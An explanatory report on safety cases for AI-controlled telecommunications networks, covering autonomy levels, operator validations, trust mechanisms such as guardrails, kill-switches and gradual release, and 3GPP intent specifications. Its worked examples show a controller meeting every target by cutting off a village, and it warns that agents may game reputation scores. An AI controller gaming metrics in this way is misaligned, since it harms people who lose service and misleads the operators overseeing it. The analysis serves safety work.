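# Safety cases for autonomous telecommunications networks

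## What is a self-driving network, and what is a safety case for one?

A self-driving network, more often called an "autonomous network" in the industry, is a telecommunications network in which software, rather than staff, makes many of the operating decisions, such as which radio transmitters to power, which route traffic takes and how much capacity a service gets. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the European standards body ETSI, describes one as a network that configures, optimises, repairs and protects itself and learns from experience. It adds that the idea does not depend on artificial intelligence, and fixed rules can indeed do much of the work. But operators (the companies that run networks) are now handing decisions to learned models and to systems built around large language models, which are harder to predict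 than fixed rules. These operators need grounds for believing that the software will work safely. A safety case is one way to set out those grounds. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### The parts of a mobile network

When someone makes a call, the phone exchanges radio signals with a nearby base station. The base stations and their antennas form the radio access network (RAN). The transport network, made up of fibre cables, microwave links and routers, carries the traffic onward to the core. The core is a set of computers that check who the subscriber is, track the phone's location, set up the call or data session, and connect it to other networks, including emergency call centres. Engineers use management systems to read measurements and alarms from the network and change its settings.

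*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes every part of a network in terms of what software can observe, such as counters, logs and alarms, and what software can change, such as configuration settings. A controller is any software that decides on changes to the network and makes them, whether it uses rules, a learned model or a language model.

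How many users a wrong setting affects depends on where it is in the network. A misconfigured base station disrupts service in the surrounding streets. A fault in the core can cut off every subscriber, and a management system can send the same wrong value to thousands of base stations at once. On 22 February 2024, the US operator AT&T added misconfigured equipment to its mobile network without proper review, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet*. The resulting outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected all 50 states. The Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), a summary of the investigation by the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), lists more than 125 million devices without service, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 failed attempts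 to reach the emergency number 911.

The Canadian operator Rogers is another example. In July 2022, a failure in the core of its data network cut off mobile and fixed-line service to more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). A controller allowed to change settings like these can affect as much of the network as the engineers it replaces, and it may act many times a night without anyone watching.

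### From scripts to agents

A controller might switch off radio carriers at night to save energy. A carrier is a band of frequencies on which a base station transmits. A busy site has several, but often needs fewer in the early hours of the morning. The controller has to choose which carriers to turn off, and when to turn them off and back on.

In the 1960s, staff would have made a choice of that kind. AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York in 1962 to monitor its long-distance network. Zhang and colleagues recount that people in control centres of that generation followed the state of the network on large electronic boards and decided when to step in. Later systems turned the routine part of this work into scripts and rules. A script for the energy task might turn a carrier off at 1:00 and on again at 5:00, whatever happens in between. This is open-loop automation, in which the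 software carries out a fixed plan and no measurement corrects it.

A closed loop adds the measurement. ETSI's specification of closed loops for network management (2021) defines one as a mechanism that monitors and regulates a set of resources or services to reach a specific goal. It needs at least a monitoring stage and an execution stage, and most designs put analysis and decision between them. If a delayed train lets its passengers off in a quiet suburb at 3:00, the energy controller can detect the extra network traffic and switch the carrier back on. ETSI also wants people to be able to set and change the loop's goals, monitor its performance, and approve or reject its actions.

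For a long time people wrote the rules inside such loops. An engineer could read a rule and work out what it would do, but someone had to retune it whenever traffic patterns shifted. From the 2000s onward, two developments reduced the need for handwritten rules. Software-defined networking moved routing decisions from individual devices into central programs, and measurement became much finer. Together these gave machine learning something to control and data to train on. A learned energy controller may contain no written threshold. Instead, a model trained on past or simulated traffic maps network measurements to actions. Engineers can test that mapping, but they cannot inspect it line by line as they could a rule.

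The form of the instructions also changed. ETSI's *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026), the European edition of a specification by the mobile standards partnership 3GPP, distinguishes a policy from an intent. A policy specifies what to do when a condition occurs, such as which steps to take if average data speed in an area falls below a threshold. An intent is a machine-readable statement of the outcome the operator wants, such as keeping average data speed in that area above a certain value. It does not include the steps to reach that outcome. The party that states an intent is its owner, and the system that accepts it and tries to fulfil it is the intent handler.

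Energy saving is one of the specification's use cases. The owner can set an area, a maximum energy consumption and a minimum level of service for users, along with conditions such as an allowed window from 1:00 to 5:00 am or a radio load under 50 per cent. The choice of carriers is left to the handler because it may find a better combination than an engineer would have prescribed. However, a combination can then take effect without anyone at the operator having considered it.

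An agent is a controller built around a language model that plans steps and calls tools. An engineer might type a request to cut night-time energy use in the northern district without hurting service, and the agent would look up the sites, query their traffic history, draft a plan and call the software that switches carriers on and off. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) describes this as a qualitative break from automation that runs predefined scripts. But *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, places agents in the older tradition of autonomic computing, in which computer systems manage themselves. It also notes that methods based on causal reasoning and dependency maps already locate some faults with less computation and in a way people can follow.

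An agent's most important property for a safety argument is its open-endedness. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, contrast agents with models trained for one optimisation task. An agent's behaviour depends on the plan it generates, how it interprets its context and its exchanges with outside tools, so it is difficult to guarantee that its decisions stay within expected bounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, recent systems and prototypes mostly deal with this by having the language model interpret the request and propose a change, while separate controllers, with their own checks and authorisation, carry it out. Zhang and colleagues also caution against judging how far to trust a network by how much of it is automated, since a system can automate a great deal with narrow knowledge and little ability to check itself.

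### The organisations that write the standards

Much of the vocabulary above comes from a handful of bodies whose names recur throughout the field:

- 3GPP writes the technical specifications for mobile systems such as 4G and 5G, including the way an intent owner hands an intent to a handler.
- ETSI ZSM, the Zero-touch network and Service Management group at ETSI, specifies how closed loops run and how loops in different parts of a network coordinate.
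- The O-RAN Alliance specifies open interfaces within the RAN and a controller platform, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), whose fast version runs applications called xApps and whose slow version runs rApps.
- TM Forum, an industry association, publishes a scale of autonomy levels from 0 (manual) to 5 (autonomous in all scenarios).
- NGMN, an alliance led by mobile operators, issues use cases, requirements and architectural principles.

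Their documents explain how to build controllers and connect them, but don't establish whether a given controller is safe to switch on. For example, Belter and Głąbowski point out that the O-RAN platform lets an operator deploy applications from independent developers but does not guarantee that the applications' decisions will be compatible.

### Safety cases

Other industries have had to justify systems that no standard fully anticipated. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. Most recently, safety cases were adopted for high-rise housing after 72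 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

At the same time, regulators began to set goals and leave companies to show how they met them, instead of prescribing how to build and run a plant. They reasoned that those who develop and operate a system know best how to make it safe, especially where technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI in networks.

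A safety case consists of claims, the evidence that supports them, and an argument that connects the two. A careful one also includes a search for defeaters, which are reasons the support might fail. The AT&T outage provides a good example. AT&T builds and operates FirstNet, a network for US police, fire and ambulance crews, under contract. The reasoning for relying on FirstNet, written as a safety case, might have been as follows.

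- Claim: emergency crews keep their service when AT&T's commercial network fails.
- Argument: crews' traffic passes through a core of its own, so a fault in the commercial core cannot reach it.
- Evidence: the public authority responsible for FirstNet told Congress in its annual report for 2023 that the network had its own core.
- Defeater: the two networks may share some element that the word "core" does not cover.

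On 22 February 2024 FirstNet went down too, for about three hours. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *February 2024 FirstNet Authority’s Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage* (2024) records that officials at one agency had understood FirstNet to be a "shield" that would never fail. Because an error in expanding AT&T's network had brought it down, the inspectors questioned whether the two cores were independent in every element. The evidence was a general statement about architecture, but the claim needed specific evidence about every component whose failure could cut off an ambulance. Writing the argument down shows that somebody has to look for the shared component, although it does not find it.

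A compliance checklist, unlike a safety case, lists practices for operators to follow. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement...* (2024), a public notice on network reliability, recommends that operators changing a network keep a documented plan for backing out, try new procedures in a lab that simulates the real network and its load, verify complex changes before committing them, and test again afterwards. The FCC's staff concluded that these practices, all in place for almost a decade or longer, would probably have prevented the AT&T outage or made it less severe.

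But the FCC's checklist suits changes that people prepare, schedule and review, whereas the energy controller makes its own changes, perhaps hundreds in a night, in combinations that no lab has tested. An operator could tick the box for a back-out plan and still not know whether the plan works after the controller has altered forty sites and a neighbouring controller has reacted to all of them. In a safety case, the operator would have to make a specific claim, for instance that it can restore any carrier within a stated number of minutes, and support it with test results.

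A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the review that followed highlighted how safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that robust evidence that they work as a way to regulate is also lacking. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. A safety case is therefore little reassurance in itself, though good evidence within it might be.

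### What the operator has to show

The top-level claim in a network controller's safety case is that the controller pursues what the operator meant without causing unacceptable side effects. A side effect here is harm to something not mentioned in the intent.

The energy controller can fail on either half alone. Suppose the operator asks for lower consumption in one district, and the controller achieves it by pushing phones onto base stations just across the district boundary, which then use more power. The controller has met the target as written, but it fails the first half because the electricity bill is unchanged. Now suppose the bill does fall by the amount the operator hoped, but a farmhouse at the edge of coverage loses the only carrier that reached it. The controller did what the operator meant, but it fails the second half because somebody at the farmhouse can't call an ambulance.

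3GPP's specification, in the ETSI edition, warns that energy-saving actions may degrade users' experience and can conflict with other changes to the network, and that their effect on service is hard to judge beforehand. It therefore lets the owner put a service target, such as data speed or delay, in the intent alongside the energy target. This is sensible, but it protects only what the owner thought to write down and can measure. A target for average data speed may still miss a loss of signal at the farmhouse, because the average covers only phones that have a connection. When a phone with a slower than average connection loses its signal, the average goes up. To support the second half of the claim, the operator therefore needs measurements beyond those used as the controller's targets, and it needs to decide in advance which losses it would refuse to accept, however much energy they saved.

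## How much do operators let AI decide, and how do they justify it?

Operators hand decisions to software one job at a time, and many track their progress on TM Forum's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy levels, which resembles the one for self-driving cars. Some operators cite their level as a reason to trust their networks. But the scale measures how much work software does without people, and an operator can reach a high level without showing that the software is safe.

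### The autonomy levels

At Level 0 people run the network, and software only helps monitor it. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report on AI agents from the operators' point of view, puts most operators at Levels 2 or 3 today. At those levels software automates tasks within separate parts of the network, but people still approve decisions and coordinate work across them. At Level 4 software carries out most operational processes within the operator's policies, and people mainly handle exceptions. At Level 5 software can also handle unforeseen situations, creating new agents if necessary.

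TM Forum scores five activities: setting the intent, awareness of what is happening, analysis, decision and execution. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), a Level 4 system shares the first with people and does the other four itself. At Level 3, the energy controller might draft a plan for the night and wait for an engineer to approve it. At Level 4, it would carry out the plan and check the results, but the operator would still decide how much energy to save and what service to protect. At Level 5, the software could set those goals too.

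An operator can be at Level 4 for one job and at Level 2 for most others, because TM Forum's definition limits Level 4 to "select scenarios". A scenario combines one type of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. In June 2026 the Australian operator NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation for protecting its fixed wireless service against atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. An agent predicts the loss of quality, isolates the cause, applies a fix and can roll it back, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News suggests asking which cases fall outside that flow, how often they occur and who is on duty when they do.

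### What a Level 4 validation measures

Operators can score themselves with TM Forum's Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET), which has a questionnaire for each scenario. More than 30 had done so by June 2025, when TM Forum launched a second service, Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation (ANLAV). The announcement, published in Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, describes ANLAV as turning an operator's own evaluation into an independently audited benchmark. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) explains that only evaluators who have completed the organization's training can submit an assessment.

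The audit starts from material the operator chooses. TM Forum describes its certification programmes in general as paid checks of a "self-driven, artifact-based assessment". The applicant gathers the evidence, TM Forum's experts verify and score it, and TM Forum publishes the result if the applicant agrees. If ANLAV works the same way, an operator that scores badly can keep the result to itself.

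The Danish operator TDC NET and its supplier Ericsson received the first validation, for saving energy in the RAN. According to Ericsson (2025), the software had managed TDC NET's live network since May 2024. It adapts to the traffic at each site or group of sites and saves as much energy as it can without harming customers' experience. In 2024 it cut the energy needed to carry a gigabyte of data by about 5 per cent in the part of the network it covered, saving around 800 megawatt-hours. The software scored full marks, but Ericsson's announcement gives no figures for dropped calls, lost coverage or reversed actions, so readers cannot use it to check the claim about customers' experience.

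The questionnaire for this scenario did not require such figures. TM Forum's *GB1059H RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0* (2025) says its purpose is to assess the autonomy level and describes the assessment as process-based. The nine questions appear in Entel Peru's *ANL Assessment and evidences* (2026), the evidence for that operator's validated level of 3.39. Each question is worth 10 or 15 per cent of the score, and the top answer always describes software doing the step by itself. On decision-making, for example, full marks go to a system that evaluates the possible solutions and picks the best "without human intervention". The next answer down describes the same system with a person confirming its choice, so an operator that adds an engineer's approval as a safety measure scores lower.

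The questionnaire does cover service quality. The intent has to include performance targets, such as users' data speed, and two questions are about how the system finds and explains problems caused by energy saving. The answers show whether software or a person finds the problems, but not how many there were, how long they lasted or whether anyone failed to reach an emergency number.

Entel Peru's file contains some of the missing information anyway. Its controller gives each sector a daily score based on seven KPIs. In the weighting shown, download speed counts for half and dropped calls for 15 per cent. If the score rises enough above that of the previous seven days, the controller saves energy more aggressively, and if it falls enough, less aggressively. A second check compares each key indicator with its own average over the past week and treats a large enough deviation, two standard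 deviations in the file's example, as deterioration. If download speed normally averages 20 megabits per second with a standard deviation of 2, a drop to 16 would count as deterioration.

A log from 31 December 2025 lists 16 energy-saving changes that the system failed to deliver because service in the cell had deteriorated. Nine of the entries list weak coverage. The log is evidence that the check works on a live network, but also that service got worse in some cells. Entel Peru attributes at least some of the decline in signal quality to switching off carriers. How many phones lost service, and for how long, would matter a great deal in a safety case but does not affect the autonomy level.

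Other files are weaker. China Mobile Anhui (2025) gave itself the top answer to all nine questions and an overall score of 4. The weights in its summary table differ from those in the questionnaire and add up to 110 per cent. This doesn't change the average, since every answer scored 4, but an audit should catch the error. Ooredoo Kuwait (2026) answers the question about translating intents in almost the same sentence as Entel Peru, presumably because a shared supplier drafted both answers.

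Among the public material from TM Forum, NGMN and these operators, such files come closest to a safety case. They contain a claim about the autonomy level, supported by screenshots, logs and descriptions of algorithms. They don't include a list of ways the controller could hurt someone, an argument that the evidence rules those out, or a search for defeaters.

Outside testing can make the scores more reliable. EANTC, a test laboratory, directly examined a Huawei system of routers and management software. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* reports scores of 4.0 for setting up services, 3.6 for fault management and 3.8 for optimisation. TM Forum's March 2026 progress report, as summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, found the organisation's own self-assessment, ANLET, too subjective and high-level. Participants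 in a discussion recounted in TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* wanted Level 4 results backed by measurements from real deployments, including service availability. A safety claim would also need evidence about rare and severe failures.

Some public statements claim much more than the scores support. Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, received a full Level 4 score for managing data throughput. The announcement, in TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum’s world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy*, concludes that the network is "well-equipped to support mission-critical applications" in public safety and healthcare. That conclusion holds only if software that manages data speed without people also protects calls that lives depend on, and a throughput score is not evidence that it does.

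### How far operators have got

Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and that 81 per cent of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030. The validations cover individual scenarios, and operators are much less advanced across their whole operations. Fierce Network reports that in TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19 per cent a year earlier.

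The consultancy Accenture found far less automation, with 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1 and only 22 per cent expecting to reach Level 4 by 2030. The two forecasts are partly compatible, since a company can aim for a target it doesn't expect to hit. The estimates of current automation are harder to reconcile, because TM Forum and NGMN both put most operators at Levels 2 to 3. The samples differ, and people scoring their own companies on a loosely defined scale may well disagree. None of these percentages is reliable enough to show how much of the world's network traffic depends on autonomous software.

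Reports about individual operators give a better idea of what the software does:

- T-Mobile US made about 30,000 antenna adjustments with its autonomous network during a winter storm in January 2026, according to its chief technology officer.
- China Mobile reports cutting staff effort in back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30 per cent, and average repair times by 30 per cent, after reaching Level 4 in its operations centres.
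- Rakuten Mobile runs Level 4 energy saving on its live network in Japan and saves about 20 per cent of the RAN's energy. The source is its sister company Rakuten Symphony, which sells network software, in an article by Kanukolanu (2026), *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks*.

The companies supplied these figures, which describe benefits, but they do show that software already makes more changes to live networks than any engineer could review one by one. People still handle the hard cases. The research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

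### The operators' argument for trust

The NGMN Alliance report contains the fullest public account of why an operator might trust an agent at Level 4. It sets a demanding standard, that operators should be able to trust the AI as much as a skilled person in the same job, and lists mechanisms that should together meet it. Each mechanism supports safety only if some further assumption holds, and the report leaves most of these assumptions unstated.

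The first group of mechanisms restricts what an agent can do. Under least privilege, every agent has a provable identity, a narrow role and permissions that expire once a task is finished. An energy agent restricted in this way could not reconfigure the core network, and an impostor could not easily take its place. But these restrictions prevent harm only if the harmful actions are outside the agent's permissions. An energy agent needs permission to switch off carriers, and one of those may be the only carrier that reaches the farmhouse.

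A TM Forum project called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks builds on the same idea by checking each action against policy and recording what happened. Telefónica's Patricia Díez Muñoz, quoted by TM Forum, argues that operators will trust agents only if they can verify who is acting, control what is allowed and prove what happened. The project team demonstrated the system at TM Forum's DTW Ignite event in June 2026. A demonstration can show that the parts work together, but not how often they would fail on a live network.

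Guardrails restrict individual commands. NGMN proposes one check on requests before they reach the operator's policy rules and another on commands before they reach the network, partly because agents can hallucinate commands. These checks rely on the rule writers having foreseen the dangerous commands, and on the danger being visible in a single command. Switching off one carrier, for example, may be harmless until a neighbouring one is also switched off. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems*, a supplier's white paper, recommends building such guards from ordinary algorithms so that malicious text cannot corrupt them as it can a language model. It also says that nobody can test such open-ended systems exhaustively, so the guards have to catch whatever the tests missed.

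NGMN also wants agents to try proposed changes on a digital twin before making them. The results are reassuring to the extent that the real network, with its customers and other controllers, responds as the twin did. Ericsson describes a similar approach to moving an energy-saving controller from a simulator to a customer's network. Before the move, engineers calculated which measurements most influenced the controller's decisions. Afterwards, they used short plain-language summaries of its behaviour to check that it was acting as expected. Ericsson reports that this established the customer's trust. But these summaries describe what a controller usually does. For example, one of Ericsson's summaries says that a different controller tilts antennas up when signal quality is good and throughput is high. Such a summary could easily leave out a rare exception, such as a dangerous response to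 an unusual traffic pattern.

According to *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026), the equipment maker Cisco adds confidence scores and human validation to the list. A confidence score helps if the agent is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. An operator would have to check this on its own network, particularly for unusual faults, of which the agent has seen few examples.

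Human approval is the most familiar safeguard. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the operator wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes. This is a reasonable compromise if the operator can tell in advance which changes are critical. Replacing core software obviously is, but switching off one lightly used carrier looks routine, so it would probably go ahead without human approval even if it cut off a farmhouse that relied on it.

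NGMN asks for consoles and kill-switches that let engineers step in when agents act without approval, with an orderly shutdown that protects the live network. An override works only if someone notices the problem in time and stopping the agent leaves the network in a safe state. Ericsson warns that some systems act faster than a person can perceive and react.

Once an action has begun, monitoring should detect abnormal behaviour and trigger containment and rollback. This protects customers if the harm shows up in the measurements and the operator can still undo it. Rollback can restore a carrier, for example, but it can't connect an emergency call that has already failed.

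Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely grant if it cannot prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Good audit logs would establish what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits, and with explanations they might help establish why it acted. They would also make investigations much easier and help the operator correct mistakes. However, an agent that stays within badly set limits can still do damage.

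Some operators rely more directly on results. A TM Forum project called Building trust in ANL4 draws on a deployment at the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. TM Forum reports 20 per cent fewer major incidents, 20 per cent shorter repair times and 56 per cent fewer hours of lost service. But these figures come from the operator and are not compared with an area where engineers worked as before. TM Forum also credits the project with a 10 per cent rise in revenue per user, which suggests that other things changed as well. Agents could also introduce a new and more serious kind of incident even as the total falls, so a safety case would need to examine each remaining incident.

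### Does good behaviour under supervision predict good behaviour without it?

NGMN's answer to this uncertainty is gradual release. An operator first runs a Level 4-capable system under supervision, or on a small part of the network, and gives it more freedom as trust grows. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Philippe Ensarguet describes a similar progression in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across parts of the network. Orange wants to earn trust and prove business value at each step.

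Gradual release is far better than switching on an untested controller everywhere, because early mistakes affect few customers. But it justifies later autonomy only if good behaviour in one stage predicts good behaviour in the next. That prediction is unreliable for three reasons.

Supervision makes a controller's safety record harder to interpret. Suppose engineers review an energy controller's plan every evening and reject the few that look wrong. If the network has no failures for three months, both the controller and the engineers contributed to that result. To judge the controller alone, the operator would need to count the rejected plans, and it still wouldn't know how much harm they would have caused. Engineers who have approved 80 good plans in a row may also read the next one less carefully, so later plans may have received less supervision than the record suggests.

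The length of the record matters too. Suppose the controller switches 200 carriers a night for 90 nights, 18,000 in all, without a serious failure. If each action had the same independent probability *p* of causing one, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^18,000, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is greater than about 1 in 6,000. The trial therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates worse than about 1 in 6,000 actions, though the real rate may be far lower. At 200 actions a night, a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean about one serious failure a month. If the operator then extended the controller to fifty districts of the same size, with 10,000 actions a night, the same rate would mean more than one serious failure a night on average.

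The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that later conditions will resemble those of the trial. Ninety quiet summer nights provide little evidence about performance in a winter storm, and fifty districts may contain controllers that the first district lacked. An operator could strengthen the case by deliberately testing rare conditions and deciding in advance what evidence it needs before each expansion. NGMN's proposal for phased autonomy doesn't specify how long a trial should last or how many failures should stop it.

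NGMN would go further and turn the record into a reputation score. The system would log what each agent committed to do and whether it did it, give recent evidence more weight, and use the score to decide each agent's tasks and permissions. The score could help an operator spot an agent that is getting worse, but it would cover only what the agent committed to. An energy agent that commits to a 10 per cent saving and delivers it would score well even if the farmhouse lost coverage. NGMN also expects score thresholds to encourage good behaviour. That would work only if agents respond to their scores, and an agent trained to raise its score might do so without improving the service.

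### What NGMN regards as unsettled

NGMN reports wide industry agreement on access controls, testing in simulation, monitoring and audit logs. It lists two open questions. The first is whether agents should keep learning and changing their behaviour in production, which complicates verification and control. The second is how to measure and certify trustworthiness, including whether agents should need something like a driving licence. That debate dates back to at least 2022, when a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, published *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond*.

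The report also identifies twelve gaps in current standards, though NGMN cautions that some may already have solutions. Several are commercial or technical, such as the cost of running language models and the lack of a common protocol for agents from different suppliers. Others undermine the argument for trust directly:

- Security frameworks do not yet define how to manage an agent's identity and permissions across different parts of the network, which least privilege requires.
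- Standards give little guidance on how engineers should receive warnings from agents and check or override their decisions. NGMN notes that many of the necessary interfaces do not exist yet.
- Operators lack detailed frameworks for testing and certifying agents and for promoting them to more responsible work. Gradual release depends on exactly these.
- Agents in different parts of the network have no standard way to share what they know about its condition, so they may work at cross purposes.

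Some of the mechanisms NGMN lists are therefore still only planned. An operator can't cite an override console in a safety case until someone has built it and shown that engineers can use it under pressure. In September 2026, TM Forum similarly advised caution, urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as the agents go into production (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*).

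Continued learning also weakens evidence that the operator already has. NGMN notes that an agent that passed certification may no longer pass after it adapts. A clean trial or a high reputation score also describes an earlier version of the agent. An operator could freeze the energy controller after each round of testing and accept that it will adapt more slowly to new traffic patterns. If the operator lets the controller keep learning, it has to decide how much the controller can change before the old results no longer apply, and NGMN doesn't propose a limit.

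## How does an operator tell the network what it wants, and what can be lost on the way?

Freezing a controller keeps its behaviour stable, but a stable controller can still pursue the wrong goal. An engineer's wish first becomes a request, then an intent with numerical targets, and finally settings on base stations. Part of the wish can get lost in three ways:

- The operator may state its wish incompletely. An engineer asks for lower energy use at night and doesn't mention that every village must keep its signal.
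- Software or staff may mistranslate the statement. The engineer writes "the northern district", and the intent lists the cells of the north-eastern one.
- The KPI in the intent may be a poor measure of the wish. The engineer wants good coverage for everyone, but the KPI counts only phones that report their signal strength.

Each loss needs different evidence. An operator can test translation on thousands of sample requests, but even a perfect result wouldn't show that its real requests are complete or that its KPIs are well chosen.

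### What an intent contains

3GPP's specification of intents is TS 28.312. In its Release 19 version, which ETSI published in April 2026, an intent consists of one or more expectations. An expectation applies to an object, such as the radio network in a district, and contains targets, which are the results the owner wants. Each target has a name, a condition and a value, for example "average download speed", "greater than" and "20 megabits per second". Contexts have the same three parts, but they state when or where the targets apply. With illustrative numbers, the energy-saving goal might look like this:

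| Part of the intent | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | Radio network in the northern district |
| Context | Between 1:00 and 5:00 |
| Context | Radio load below 50 per cent |
| Target | Energy use below 3,200 kilowatt-hours a night (now 4,000) |
| Target | Average download speed above 20 megabits per second |
| Target | Fewer than 2 per cent of phones below 5 megabits per second |
| Reporting | Assess the targets over one week, and report any that the handler misses |

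Targets and contexts are easy to confuse because they look alike. In one of the specification's examples, an owner wants fewer than 2 per cent of radio links to fail when the load is above 50 per cent. If the load condition is listed as a target, the handler may treat a load above 50 per cent as a goal. The same mistake in the energy intent would make low traffic a goal, which the handler could reach by turning users away. A format check would not catch either mistake.

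The owner can rank the targets, give them weights and assign the whole intent a priority from 1 (highest) to 100. The default is 1, so if the owner leaves the field empty, an intent to save energy gets the same priority as the owner's most urgent intents.

Under the specification, network data must be able to show whether the handler has fulfilled an intent. This makes automatic checking possible, but a wish such as "everyone should be able to call an ambulance" has to be turned into a KPI before it can be included in an intent.

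### From creation to report

An intent goes through the following steps:

1. Before committing to anything, the owner can ask the handler what is achievable. The handler runs simulations or other evaluations without changing the network. It might offer one combination with lower energy use and another with faster downloads.
2. The owner creates the intent, and the handler acknowledges it.
3. The handler checks feasibility, meaning whether it can meet the targets and whether the intent conflicts with others. If the answer is no, it gives reasons and recommends changes.
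4. The handler translates the intent into management tasks, policies or further intents for other handlers.
5. The handler acts, keeps measuring and reports on the results. If it fulfils an intent but later falls short, the state changes to "degraded".

The feasibility check shows only that the handler expects to meet the targets. A plan that cuts off a village may be perfectly feasible.

Translating an intent may involve several companies. In the specification's examples, a customer wants a communication service for a group of vehicles at a certain time. The service provider's intent specifies a network service that supports 500 vehicles at once on a particular highway, and the network operator's intent specifies coverage and data speed in an area. A person or program has to choose numbers the customer never gave. If 700 vehicles turn up, the provider's and operator's intents may both be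 fulfilled while some vehicles have no service.

3GPP doesn't standardise the handler's internal methods, so two handlers that comply with TS 28.312 can respond to the same intent with very different changes. Compliance shows that the owner and handler can exchange intents and reports, but not that the handler translates intents well.

The handler also reports a conflict when it recognises that pursuing one target makes another worse. The two targets may belong to the same expectation, different expectations or different intents. The handler can suspend an intent, recommend a revised one or follow priorities that the owner has set. These reports cover conflicts between stated goals, but controllers can also interfere with one another even when their goals are compatible.

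### Who decides whether an intent is fulfilled

The handler sets the status to "fulfilled". Release 19 defines this status as the handler's own assessment and notes that the owner may judge the result differently. In the Release 17 text, 3GPP's *Information model definition for Intent (MnS component typeB)*, the owner may respond with a "fulfilment satisfaction report" that confirms the result or gives the owner's evaluation. Release 19 drops the sentence describing this report but lets the owner return a satisfaction index for solutions that the handler has proposed or deployed.

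In a safety case, a "fulfilled" status is therefore weak evidence, because the handler is assessing its own results. It supports the claim that the handler's measurements met the targets, as the handler interpreted them. The status would be more useful with the measured values and a list of the base stations that the handler changed, but both are optional in ETSI's edition, and suppliers choose the list's format. An operator that wants to use them as evidence should require them in its contract with the supplier.

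A satisfaction report from the owner can be much stronger evidence if the owner uses other data, such as test calls, signal measurements from a vehicle or customer complaints. If the owner is another piece of software reading the same counters, its report adds almost no evidence.

A long reporting period can also hide an outage. The energy intent applies for four hours a night, or 28 hours a week. Suppose downloads average 24 megabits per second except for 20 minutes one night, when the whole district loses service. Even if the handler counts those minutes as zero, the weekly average only falls to about 23.7, well above the target of 20.

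### How a controller can meet every target and cut off a village

Suppose 10,000 phones are connected in the northern district at night, and their average download speed is 24 megabits per second. Of these, 300 get less than 5 megabits per second, including 200 in a village that depends on a single carrier and gets only 4. The district meets its target for average speed but misses its target for slow phones, because 3 per cent of phones are below the threshold and the limit is 2 per cent.

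The controller now switches off the village's carrier. As with the farmhouse, the 200 phones that lose their signal drop out of the statistics. Among the remaining 9,800 phones, the average speed rises to 24.4 megabits per second, and the share of slow phones falls to about 1 per cent. Energy use also falls. Cutting off the village moves the controller closer to all three targets, so a controller that searches for the best combination of carriers would favour one that leaves the village without signal.

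The wish was incomplete because the owner never mentioned that the village must keep its service, and the speed KPIs were poor measures of service. Adding a coverage target would fix the omission but might not fix the measurement. In 3GPP's coverage use case, the handler analyses signal strengths and locations reported by phones. A phone without a signal can't send a report until it reconnects, so a KPI based only on recent reports could leave out the village again.

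A better measure would keep the same places or people in the calculation whatever happens to their signal. The operator could compare the number of connected phones in each village with the number at the same hour a week earlier, or place a test device there. 3GPP's model also allows a separate expectation for each area, so that good service in town can't make up for a lack of service in the village. But more targets leave the controller less freedom to save energy, and the weekly comparison could trigger false alarms on a holiday weekend. The operator would still have to identify every place that needs protection, including the farmhouse outside the village.

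### What negotiation and utility functions add

Release 19 includes negotiation features for this kind of problem. In an example from ETSI's edition, an owner asks only for a 20 per cent cut in energy use. One solution might reduce coverage and another the number of users. The handler can list the possible outcomes and their expected impacts for the owner to choose from.

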